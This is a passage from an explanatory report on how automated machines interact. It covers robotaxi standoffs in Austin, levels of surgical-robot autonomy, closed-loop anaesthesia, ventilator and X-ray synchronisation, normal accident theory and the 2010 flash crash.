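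Messages don't guarantee stability, however, because designers can use the benefit to shorten the gaps between vehicles. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system for older vehicles that prioritises small, fixed gaps over strict string stability. Its designers expect each vehicle to overshoot more than the one in front. They simulated 30 identical vehicles, ten more than the maximum an earlier paper had suggested, to find where the growing overshoot would reach the limits of the brakes and engines. That point determines how long a platoon can safely be. The approach is reasonable for a convoy that one operator assembles and counts, but on an open road nobody controls how many cars join the back of a line.

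A communication link that lets cars follow more closely also needs a fallback. If the messages stop, a car following at 0.6 seconds is too close to rely on its own sensors alone, and it has to widen the gap without slowing so sharply that it starts a wave of braking behind it.

### Three robotaxis on a narrow street

Cars in a lane all travel in the same direction, but when two cars meet head-on between rows of parked vehicles, one has to go first. Human drivers usually settle which one with a wave or a flash of the headlights.

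By the autumn of 2026, three companies were running robotaxis in Austin, Texas. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (凤凰网, 2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news portal, gives the dates. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began paid rides there in March 2025 and had about 250 cars in the city. Amazon's Zoox followed in March 2026 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla opened its Cybercab service to the public in September, and *Tesla launches Cybercab in Austin* (Aldis, 2026) covered the launch event for local television.

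In October, bystanders filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab blocking one another. The blog post *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier ones between two cars. According to 凤凰网, the Waymo and the Zoox came face to face in a narrow street with cars parked along both sides, and the Cybercab got caught up in it. The article cites the person who filmed the scene as saying that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room. The Cybercab went back and forth several times without clearing the street.

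The article attributes the standoff to the lack of any way for rival companies' cars to negotiate. Herger suggests instead that companies trained their cars to handle erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Both explanations are plausible, but neither account includes records from the vehicles, so the video is much better evidence that the standoff happened than of what caused it.

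A second case, in early November, began in a more ordinary way. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the account of Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. Dowling said that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while another Waymo came up behind. Dowling's photographs show the Cybercab boxed in. If the account is right, one car's driving error started the trouble, and the car behind then prevented the Cybercab from simply reversing away.

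Vehicles from the same company can also end up in a standoff. Hoodline (2025) describes a video from San Francisco in December 2025 in which two Waymos had apparently touched and a third stopped when it detected them. Other cars queued behind until, it seems, an employee arrived. Waymo could presumably link its own cars however it liked, which weakens the argument that a shared channel would have prevented the trouble in Austin.

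How often this happens is unknown. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that Austin had recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions. The figure doesn't show how many involved two automated vehicles. Growth alone will probably make such meetings more common. Chance meetings between two fleets on the same streets rise roughly with the product of their sizes, so if both fleets double, they will meet about four times as often. According to Alvarez, Tesla had more than 1,000 robotaxis registered in Texas by late October. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands into 15 US cities, its cars repeatedly meet situations for which they have no set response.

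These standoffs are more a nuisance than a danger, unless they hold up an ambulance. Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, according to the company's own figures, as reported by Alvarez. Stopping when unsure contributes to a record like that, but it can also block a street.

### Why two sensible policies can deadlock

Two cars can get stuck even when neither is faulty, as the table shows. Suppose cars A and B meet where only one can pass at a time, and each can wait or go.

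| | Car B waits | Car B goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car A waits | Neither car moves | B passes, then A |
| Car A goes | A passes, then B | They stop nose to nose |

Suppose both companies choose a cautious policy, in which a car waits whenever another car needs the same space. Both cars then stay where they are (the top left cell). If both choose an insistent policy, in which a car moves up until something blocks it, the result is the bottom right cell. Either policy works well against its opposite. A test engineer who tried the cautious car with human drivers would see it succeed with impatient ones, and with patient ones once somebody waved it through.

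The street clears only if one car waits while the other goes. Two copies of the same program with mirror-image views of the street will make the same choice every time unless the program contains a tie-breaker. This can be a traffic rule, such as the common convention that the driver with the obstruction on their side gives way, but that convention does not help where cars are parked on both sides, as they were in Austin. The cars can also choose at random. If each picks "wait" or "go" with equal odds, half of all attempts succeed, and about 97 per cent of pairs are clear within five attempts.

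The October standoff doesn't fit the table neatly. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo was insistent and the Cybercab was giving way, which should have worked. Perhaps the third vehicle left too little room, or the Cybercab abandoned each attempt before the Waymo could use the space. With three vehicles, one car can block another's path by giving way, a case the two-vehicle table doesn't include.

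A person in a control room could break the tie, much as companies' remote staff already help single cars that get stuck. But each company's staff can advise only its own car. If two remote workers both tell their cars to wait, the result is again the one in the top left cell.

### Four ways for vehicles to cooperate

SAE International, the engineering body known for its levels of driving automation, has a standard vocabulary for cooperation between road vehicles. The standard, J3216, defines four classes of cooperation, which differ in how far one participant's message commits another.

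In status sharing, a vehicle sends facts about itself and its surroundings, such as its position, its speed and what its sensors detect. This helps most with things that other cars can't yet detect, like hard braking beyond a bend. It would have helped little in Austin, where the cars were already facing each other. In intent sharing, a vehicle also sends its plan, for example to reverse into a space beside a parked van. The other car can then wait for it to finish, although two cars that send the same plan at the same moment are still stuck.

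Agreement seeking avoids this problem because the vehicles negotiate a shared plan, as the airport scheduling systems in the first section were meant to. In the last class, prescriptive cooperation, a vehicle obeys an instruction from a party with authority over it, such as a road operator closing a lane. J3216 covers only roads, but a combine that directs a tractor to move forward has the same kind of relationship with it.

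Status sharing is the class that has reached ordinary buyers. Volkswagen, for instance, sells cars in Europe with a radio that exchanges warnings with nearby vehicles. Cooperative cruise control also uses status sharing, and it uses intent sharing when a car transmits a braking command it has not yet carried out. Intent sharing and agreement seeking between cars from different makers are still mainly limited to research and trials. Instructions to robotaxis often go through people, which is slower. The Texas Tribune reports that San Antonio taught its police and firefighters how to contact a robotaxi's company for immediate help and how to redirect vehicles away from an incident.

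The technology for a common system has existed for years, so the obstacles are mostly commercial and political. A radio is of little use to its first buyers. If one car in ten has a compatible radio, only about one chance meeting in a hundred is between two cars that can communicate. Manufacturers were also divided for years between two incompatible radio technologies, and the US government dropped a proposal to require radios in new cars. Korbmacher and colleagues add that wide use would need substantial changes to infrastructure and regulation.

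These reasons explain the delay better for ordinary cars than for robotaxis. Three companies in one city could agree on a rule for narrow streets without waiting for millions of drivers to buy radios. But a robotaxi has to cope with cyclists, delivery vans and human drivers that send no messages, so a radio doesn't let its maker leave out any sensors. A company would also have to trust messages from a competitor, and would want to know who pays if its car reverses at a rival's request and hits somebody.

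Customers apply little pressure either. A farmer who owns a tractor and a baler from different makers wants them to work together and can refuse to buy machines that don't. A robotaxi passenger chooses one company and has no say over which other companies' cars it meets. A company may even gain by refusing to coordinate, since in the table an insistent car always goes first when it meets a cautious one. A company that programmed its cars to give way would give its rivals a small advantage at every meeting, until the rivals' insistent cars began to meet one another. Airliners from competing manufacturers avoided this problem because regulators required compatible equipment that directs one aircraft to climb and the other to descend.

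## How far does surgery already rely on machines acting on machines?

Most surgical robots copy a surgeon's hand movements and don't respond to other machines. The surgeon sits at a console near the patient, watches the inside of the body on a screen and moves a pair of hand controls. The robot's arms repeat the movements with small instruments. Because the surgeon controls every step, the console doesn't direct the arms on its own.

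The best-known robot of this kind is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, in which surgeons used a robot for about a quarter of minimally invasive abdominal operations and hand-held instruments for the rest. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) gives nearly the same share for all US surgery, but the two shares aren't comparable because only the second includes open surgery. It also reports that a surgeon controls the robot's every movement.

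### Six levels of autonomy

Researchers usually describe a surgical robot's independence on a scale from 0 to 5, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a version that starts at Level 1. They screened 37,981 records of devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, and found 49 surgical robots. The table shows their count beside the level names from *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*.

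| Level | Name | What the machine does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Not in the count |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Helps while the surgeon keeps continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | Carries out a set task that the surgeon starts | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and acts once the surgeon approves | 3 (6%) |
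| 4 | High-level autonomy | Performs most of a procedure with little intervention | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

This seems to be the newest count, since reviews from 2026 such as *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still quote the 86 per cent figure. Of the three Level 3 robots, one mills bone for knee and hip implants, one takes prostate samples, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. The bone-milling robot, TSolution One, designs a plan around the patient's anatomy, then cuts while the surgeon watches the tool and a monitor.

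Specialists disagree about which level the same machines belong to. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems at Level 0. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts bone milling at Level 4 because the robot removes the bone by itself after the surgeon approves the plan. It also puts laser eye surgery at Level 4. The argument that live human control can make surgery less safe is most plausible for work this fine. The shares in the table therefore depend on how strictly the person counting defines independence.

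At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon must review the robot's plan before it acts (in the loop) and then supervise the cutting (on the loop). Because of this review, the surgeon also remains answerable for the result. Lee and colleagues doubt that this oversight will be enough for more independent robots. They found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, though these included all three at Level 3. Most of the 49 reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Under this procedure, small changes can add up until the newest robot is far more complex than the one the regulator first examined.

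Like the model of four functions in the first section, the scale does not account for connections between machines. The da Vinci is a Level 1 robot even when an operating table is moving its arms. That link, called integrated table motion, is already used on patients, as is closed-loop anaesthesia, in which a brain monitor controls a drug pump. Two AI models that divide an operation between them have operated only on organs taken from dead pigs.

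### A table that moves the robot's arms

Surgeons tilt the operating table so that gravity pulls the bowel away from where they are working. This is awkward with a robot, because its instruments enter through ports, short tubes in the abdominal wall. Each instrument has to pivot at its port, or it will drag on the wall. If the table and robot are not linked, the staff remove the instruments, detach the arms from the ports, tilt the table and reattach everything.

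Simple geometry shows why the arms can't stay where they are. If the table tilts by an angle θ, a port at distance r from the table's pivot moves in a straight line by:

distance moved = 2 × r × sin(θ/2)

A tilt of 15 degrees moves a port 40 centimetres from the pivot by about 10 centimetres, so an arm that stayed still would pull the port that far out of place.

With integrated table motion, a member of staff presses a button to tilt the operating table, and the robot receives the table's movement data. The robot's arms move and stop with the table, so each instrument still pivots at its port and keeps its position relative to the patient. The staff member controls the tilt, but nobody steers the arms as they follow it. The surgeon can watch the instruments on the screen and call for a halt.

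*Precision in robotic rectal surgery using the da Vinci Xi system* (Panteleimonitis, Harper and colleagues, 2017), a technical note by surgeons from England and Portugal, describes combining the robot with table motion in operations for rectal cancer. Table motion suits these operations because the surgeon works in the upper abdomen and then in the pelvis, and each needs a different tilt. Linking the two machines requires a table designed to work with the robot, so a hospital may not be able to use one it already owns.

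### A brain monitor that sets a drug pump

In closed-loop anaesthesia, sensors on the forehead pick up the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts it into the bispectral index. The index runs from 0, for no detectable activity, to 100, for a fully awake patient. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. The monitor sends the index to a pump that infuses propofol, a drug that keeps the patient unconscious. In its simplest form, the rule for the pump would be:

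change in target concentration = K × (index − 50)

Suppose the index is 60, which means the patient is less deeply anaesthetised than intended, and K is 0.02 micrograms per millilitre for each point. The controller raises the target concentration of propofol by 0.2 micrograms per millilitre. The pump then calculates the infusion rate from a model of how the drug spreads through the body. This second step, called target-controlled infusion, is often used without the loop, with an anaesthetist reading the index and setting the target by hand.

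Researchers can therefore test a chain against nearly the same machines with a person between them. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, a multicentre trial from 2015, made this comparison with randomly assigned patients. The index stayed between 40 and 60 for 84.1 per cent of the time under the closed loop and 79.9 per cent under manual adjustment, a difference of about five minutes over two hours of surgery. Episodes of excessively deep anaesthesia were also less frequent with the loop, and very few patients in either group were too lightly anaesthetised.

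A later randomised trial, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index-guided closed-loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, included 119 children aged one to six. Children in the closed-loop group again spent more of the time at an adequate depth of anaesthesia and less of it too lightly anaesthetised. The loop adjusted the propofol more often than the anaesthetists did, which probably explains part of its advantage. It can make a small correction every time the index drifts, which is hard for an anaesthetist who has other work to do.

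Both trials assess the controller by how steadily it holds the index, but a patient whose index drifts to 62 for a few minutes may come to no harm. A few more minutes in range would matter more if they also led to fewer complications or a quicker recovery. The index is also an indirect measure of consciousness. Muscle activity or electrical interference can raise it, and the pump would then give more propofol to a patient who didn't need it. A controller that receives only the index can't compare it with the patient's blood pressure and heart rate before changing the dose, as an anaesthetist can.

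The loop also covers only part of the anaesthetist's job. *Effects of different depth of anesthesia on perioperative inflammatory reaction*, a hospital study of elderly patients having stomach surgery, connected an American company's brain monitor to a Chinese company's syringe pump. The researchers used the closed loop in both groups to compare different depths of anaesthesia, so the study did not test the loop itself. Staff still set the ventilator, the machine that breathes for the patient, and gave the drugs that started the anaesthesia. Outside the operating theatre, some insulin pumps use a similar loop with a glucose sensor.

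### One model instructs another

In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University replaced the surgeon at a da Vinci surgical robot with two AI models, one of which gives the other instructions in plain English. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the system could clip and cut the tubes attached to the gallbladder, which is an important part of removing the organ but not the whole operation. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had encountered in training.

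In the system that *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes, the planning model runs every three seconds on the five most recent images from the camera inside the surgical area. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as placing a second clip on the left tube, along with a correction and a signal that determines whether the correction replaces the instruction. The second model uses the chosen instruction and images from the main camera and the robot's wrist cameras to generate about two seconds of movement.

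The corrections matter because the task has 17 steps. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the robot could never recover from an error, it would complete all 17 only 84 per cent of the time. The team therefore trained the models on mistakes as well as on good work. According to the project page for *SRT-H*, operators deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover. In one video on the page, the robot is about to clip both tubes together when an instruction from the planner redirects it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot also corrected its own mistakes during the tests on the eight organs.

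The robot still had to pause for people to load clips and swap the clip applier for the scissors, a job a nurse usually does. Each procedure took just over five minutes, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41 per cent longer.

Eight organs are too few to establish a success rate. With no failures in eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The planner was also less accurate than the perfect record suggests, predicting the next step correctly 97 per cent of the time but choosing the right correction only 70 per cent of the time. A five-minute procedure contains about 100 planning rounds, so a 3 per cent error rate would mean about three wrong steps. Many of these errors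 do little damage because a new instruction follows within three seconds, but a later instruction cannot undo a cut through the wrong tube.

The two models belong to one system, so they form a chain in a looser sense than a monitor and a pump from different companies. They are still a useful case because a surgeon can read the messages between them. A surgeon can also speak to the system, and Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left". Because the same words can come from a person or from the planner, it is easy to put a person back into the chain.

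### From removed organs to living animals

A removed gallbladder doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), had already worked on tissue that does both when it stitched two sections of intestine together in live pigs through small incisions. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* dates the announcement to January 2022 and notes that people supervised the operation. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, STAR operated on four pigs and placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did.

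STAR operated on living tissue, but Cosmos reports that the robot needed specially marked tissue and a tightly controlled setting, and that it followed a fixed plan. SRT-H used ordinary camera images and adapted to each organ, but the organs did not move. Neither experiment shows that a robot can adapt to unmarked tissue in a living body.

Yee and colleagues came closer to surgery without a person in control in September 2026. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits, and trained a model on the recordings. The model then controlled two robot arms to operate on four other live rabbits and completed the operation in three.

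Their design also had one part that tracked the operation and another that moved the tools. A predictor was supposed to recognise from the video which phase the operation had reached, such as lifting the appendix or cutting it. It stopped working properly when they switched to a different endoscope for the live operations, so the surgeon selected each phase by pressing a key. The predictor still estimated how far each phase had progressed.

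The arms cut with an electric current, which the team allowed to switch on only under five conditions: the model's request had to exceed a threshold and occur twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator had to permit the current. The jaw condition is an interlock, like the shut gate on John Deere's baler. Although the model moves the arms, a person must still permit the most dangerous action.

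Other recent animal experiments automate less. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) tested a robot that holds the camera in a live pig and keeps it pointed at the surgeon's instruments. The surgeon could take over with a handle, and alternated between automatic and manual control. Camera control is a sensible place to start because a badly aimed camera spoils the view but doesn't cut tissue. Automated camera control is already on the market in the Senhance, one of the Level 2 robots in Lee and colleagues' count.

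Humanoid robots are a smaller step towards automation than they look. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two of them removing gallbladders from two live pigs while a senior surgeon controlled the instruments from a console throughout. The pigs' breathing and a slight drift in the robots' bases kept moving the points where the instruments had to pivot, and an automated system would also have to follow those movements.

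None of this work has reached patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reported in January 2026 that there had been no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on people. The bone-milling robots do operate on patients, but they follow a plan a surgeon approved in advance, and bone keeps its shape. Soft tissue changes shape whenever an instrument touches it, so a robot has to keep revising its plan during the operation.

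### The ventilator nobody restarted

Some machines in the operating theatre would be safer if they did act on one another. *Turn Your Alarms On!* (Lofsky, 2004) describes a 32-year-old woman who died after her ventilator was left off during gallbladder surgery. The surgeon had asked for an X-ray of the bile ducts, and the anaesthetist stopped the ventilator so that her breathing wouldn't blur the picture. The technician couldn't get the film out from under the table. The anaesthetist went to help, but the table's gears had jammed. They eventually removed the film and the operation resumed. Some time later, the anaesthetist saw on the heart monitor that her pulse was dangerously slow and realised that the ventilator was still off.

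Stopping the ventilator briefly is common and does no harm if someone restarts it promptly. Lofsky, who reviewed such cases for an insurer, concluded that anaesthetists should keep the alarms for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide switched on. This is good advice, but an alarm helps only if someone notices it and responds. In another of Lofsky's cases, staff had apparently silenced the alarms, which flashed unnoticed while a patient suffered brain damage.

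A link between the machines can remove the need to stop the ventilator at all. A patient's chest is nearly still for a moment at the top of each breath and again before the next breath begins, which can be long enough for an X-ray. In 2009 Arney, Goldman and colleagues, in *Synchronizing an X-Ray and Anesthesia Machine Ventilator*, built a system that uses these pauses. A program between the two machines reads the ventilator's settings and calculates when to take the picture:

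trigger time = start of last breath + 60 ÷ breaths per minute − exposure time − safety margin

At 12 breaths a minute, a new breath starts every five seconds. If the exposure takes 0.2 seconds and the margin is 0.1 seconds, the program triggers the X-ray 4.7 seconds after the last breath began. Just before doing so, it checks the airflow. If the flow isn't close to zero, it tries again on a later breath. It also withholds the X-ray if the ventilator has an active alarm.

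The technician holds down a button to permit the exposure and can cancel it by letting go, for example if someone walks into the room. A person therefore stays in the loop for the X-ray, while the program handles the timing. With the interlock, a timing error is much less serious than a ventilator that stays off. If the program misses the right moment, the staff wait for another breath. If it triggers too early, the picture may be blurred and the patient may need a second dose of radiation.

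Arney and colleagues also used software to check a model of the program against its safety rules. One rule allowed the X-ray to fire only when the air flow was below a set limit, and the software searched the model's possible states for any that broke this rule. Such a check is stronger than a series of successful trials, but it covers only the model, so it wouldn't reveal a ventilator that reported the wrong flow.

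The system was a laboratory demonstration. The ventilator was real, but a bellows and spring stood in for the patient's lungs, and a webcam for the X-ray machine. The ventilator could send only five to ten readings a second, because its maker had designed the connection for fault-finding and record-keeping. The program could therefore follow the air flow directly only when the breathing rate was below about eight to ten breaths a minute. For faster breathing, it relied on the formula, which assumes that the next breath will come on schedule.

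### Standards for connecting devices

Arney and colleagues distinguish between interconnected and interoperable devices. Interconnected devices work together because someone has built a link between those particular models. Interoperable devices can work with any other device that supports the same functions, as a tractor and baler with TIM are meant to. Their own system was only interconnected, and so is integrated table motion, since it needs a particular kind of table.

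Arney and colleagues followed a draft of ASTM F2761, a standard published in 2009 that describes how devices in an operating theatre should connect and work together. The devices connect to a network controller, which passes their data to a program that coordinates them for a particular task, such as timing an X-ray. The program also gives the staff a screen and controls, and a recorder can store network messages for later investigation. When someone unplugs a device, the program must continue in a limited way or, if it can't, alert the staff and shut down.

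F2761 sets out the parts of such a system but doesn't specify every message between them. The IEEE 11073 service-oriented device connectivity (SDC) family specifies many of these messages. Its core standards cover how devices find one another on a network, how they describe their measurements, settings and alarms, and how they exchange this information securely. A ventilator that follows them can report its breathing rate in a form that another company's equipment can interpret. The standards also let one device change a setting on another if the maker allows it.

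Hospitals have been slow to adopt these standards, partly because manufacturers have had little reason to build them in. Arney and colleagues found that manufacturers described their connections in technical manuals that weren't openly available, and the researchers needed help from Dräger, which made the ventilator, to build their own connection. A company that sells both the monitor and the pump may prefer a private link that encourages hospitals to buy the pair. The first hospitals to buy a ventilator with an open connection may also have no X-ray machine that can use it, and this mismatch can last a long time because hospitals keep expensive equipment for many years.

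Proving safety adds to the delay. Two approved devices may not be safe together, so somebody has to show that the ventilator, the X-ray machine and the program between them are safe as a combination. Testing each device against a common standard, as AEF does with farm machines, wouldn't show that the program had chosen the right moment for a particular patient. A hospital that assembled its own system would probably have to do some of this work, and might find it easier to keep a person between the machines.

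Some of the benefit doesn't require a network. Arney and colleagues note that the ventilator in Lofsky's case had no pause function. A ventilator that paused for a fixed time and then restarted by itself would probably have saved the patient, even without a connection to the X-ray machine. Arney and colleagues also note that their demonstrations led to a proposed change in the international standard for anaesthesia machines.

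## Why can a chain fail when every machine in it works?

If ten machines work in sequence and each gets 99.9 per cent of its handovers right, the whole chain gets about 99 per cent right. A handover here is one machine passing a signal, an instruction or a load to the next. The chance that all ten succeed is:

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

Each machine fails once in 1,000 handovers, but the chain fails about once in 100 runs. A business that ran the chain 100 times a day would have a failure roughly every day, compared with one every ten days for a single machine.

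This is a reasonable first estimate, but it makes two assumptions that don't hold in real chains. The first is that faults are independent, so that a fault in one machine doesn't make a fault in another more likely. The second is that the chain has worked if all ten handovers were right.

Backups are most vulnerable to shared faults. Suppose a machine has three backups, and each fails once in 1,000 times. If their faults are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. But if a single event that disables all three happens once in 10,000 times, the risk of losing them all is about 100,000 times higher.

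The second assumption fails even when there are no faults. The two pricing programs in the first section each followed a sensible rule without error, yet prices still rose out of control. The sum would give 100 per cent for that pair. Engineers need a different way to look for interaction failures, in which harm or breakdown results from how machines affect each other, although each works as designed. They also have more to check than the sum implies, since ten machines in a row have nine links between neighbours, but 45 pairs if any machine can affect any other.

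### How working machines get into trouble together

Feedback is a common cause. One machine's output passes through others and comes back as its own input, so a disturbance can grow on each trip round the loop, much as a slowdown grows along a line of cars that isn't string stable. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that competition pushes companies to use trading programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, leaving those people less time to react when a loop goes wrong.

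A race occurs when two processes act on the same thing and the result depends on their timing. Suppose two combines share one driverless grain cart. Each checks whether the cart is free and, if it is, calls it a second later. If they check within a second of each other, both will call it, because each combine's check was correct when made but out of date by the time it called the cart. If each combine calls the cart once every half hour at a random moment, they will clash about once every 450 hours. A week of field trials would probably miss the fault, but a company with 100 such pairs at work would have a clash every four or five hours.

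A single cause can stop several machines that never communicate with each other. Tractors from several makers may all steer by the same satellites, so jamming the satellite signal would affect them all. Copies of the same software also share its flaws. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to run on a few underlying models and so to fail in similar ways. They suggest using a wider variety of models, which would reduce shared faults but create more combinations that nobody has tested.

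Errors can spread because one machine accepts another's output as fact. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its autopilot had treated estimated positions as satellite fixes. Hammond and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by having a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they asked the model the same ten factual questions about the text. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept. The model, GPT-3.5, is old and newer ones would probably lose less, but any loss that repeats at every step will still add up.

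Machines can also have conflicting goals, as when two robotaxis both try to go first and deadlock. Machines that share a goal can still fail if they follow incompatible rules. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it. The researchers deliberately chose rules that clash, so the result doesn't show how often the problem would occur on real roads.

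### Are such accidents inevitable?

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where much of the radioactive core melted, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some systems. In the book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow identified two properties that make a system prone to them. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators may not notice. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to absorb it. Electricity grids, for example, are so tightly coupled that a disturbance in Atlanta could appear in frequency measurements in Albany, New York (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

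A baler and its tractor are tightly coupled but fairly simple, because one signal controls one speed and the driver can feel the result. Three robotaxis from rival companies on a narrow street are more complex, because no engineer has seen all three programs.

Perrow also distrusted two common responses to accidents. One is to blame "human error", which he considered a convenient label for accidents nobody could explain. The other is to add backups. As IEEE Technology and Society Magazine summarises his argument, backups add to interactive complexity and can make this kind of accident more likely.

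Critics say that the theory is too vague to test. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that it applies to very few accidents, and that its concepts are too poorly defined to show which ones. This is a serious problem because engineers have no agreed way to measure interactive complexity, as they do for the gain in a line of cars, so it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. RVS, in *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, adds that the two properties alone don't produce accidents, since a system has them even on days when nothing goes wrong.

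Perrow's categories have no scale, but they can help designers decide what to examine. Designers can measure how long a disturbance takes to travel from one machine to the next, and compare that with the time a person needs to notice and respond. They can also list every record, road or signal that two machines share. These checks won't predict when an accident will happen, but they can show where a person couldn't intervene in time.

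The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, she, Dulac and colleagues criticise both Perrow's theory and a rival school of thought for confusing safety with reliability. A grain cart that always comes when the combine signals for it is reliable, but it is dangerous if it also comes when somebody is standing in its path. A cart that often stops for no reason is fairly safe, even though it is unreliable. Making each machine more reliable therefore doesn't necessarily make the chain safer. Engineers also have to decide what must never happen, such as the cart moving towards a person, and check that the machines, the software and the people together prevent it.

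Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complex systems are hard to manage but consider Perrow too pessimistic about whether engineers can learn to do it. The history of steam engines gives their view some support. High-pressure engines caused frequent accidents in the early nineteenth century, until engineers understood them better. But that took decades, during which the people near the boilers bore the risk.

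### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it almost as quickly. Staff from the two federal regulators responsible, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. Their final findings are dated 30 September, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

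At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund used a program that set its pace by how much trading there had been in the previous minute:

contracts to sell = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute

The program ignored price and time. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so the rule was a plausible way to avoid flooding the market. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the fund's contracts and soon wanted to sell them again. According to the official explanation, as summarised in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, there were few other buyers, so these firms traded with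 one another.

Suppose each contract that the fund sells changes hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. Selling 100 contracts then adds 500 to the volume, and the program responds by selling 9% of that, or 45 more. Those lead to about 20 more, and the effect dies away. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the first 100 lead to 108 more, and the selling grows every minute. Selling starts to grow when each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, because 0.09 × 11 is close to 1. The real market was more complicated, but no program had to malfunction for the selling to speed up.

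By 2:45 p.m. the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The price then fell by 12.75 points, a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), an executive of the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that several traders had caused this fall by selling only 1,100 contracts.

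The fall could have set off another loop. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. The exchange's software checked for such a cascade and paused trading in the E-mini if it would move the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. Trading then resumed with an auction, as it did at the start of each trading day.

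This pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. and lasted five seconds, ten times as long as the fall that triggered it. It gave buyers time to return while the traders' programs could not resell anything. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause was an automatic override. A person watching the price could hardly have noticed the drop, understood it and stopped trading within half a second.

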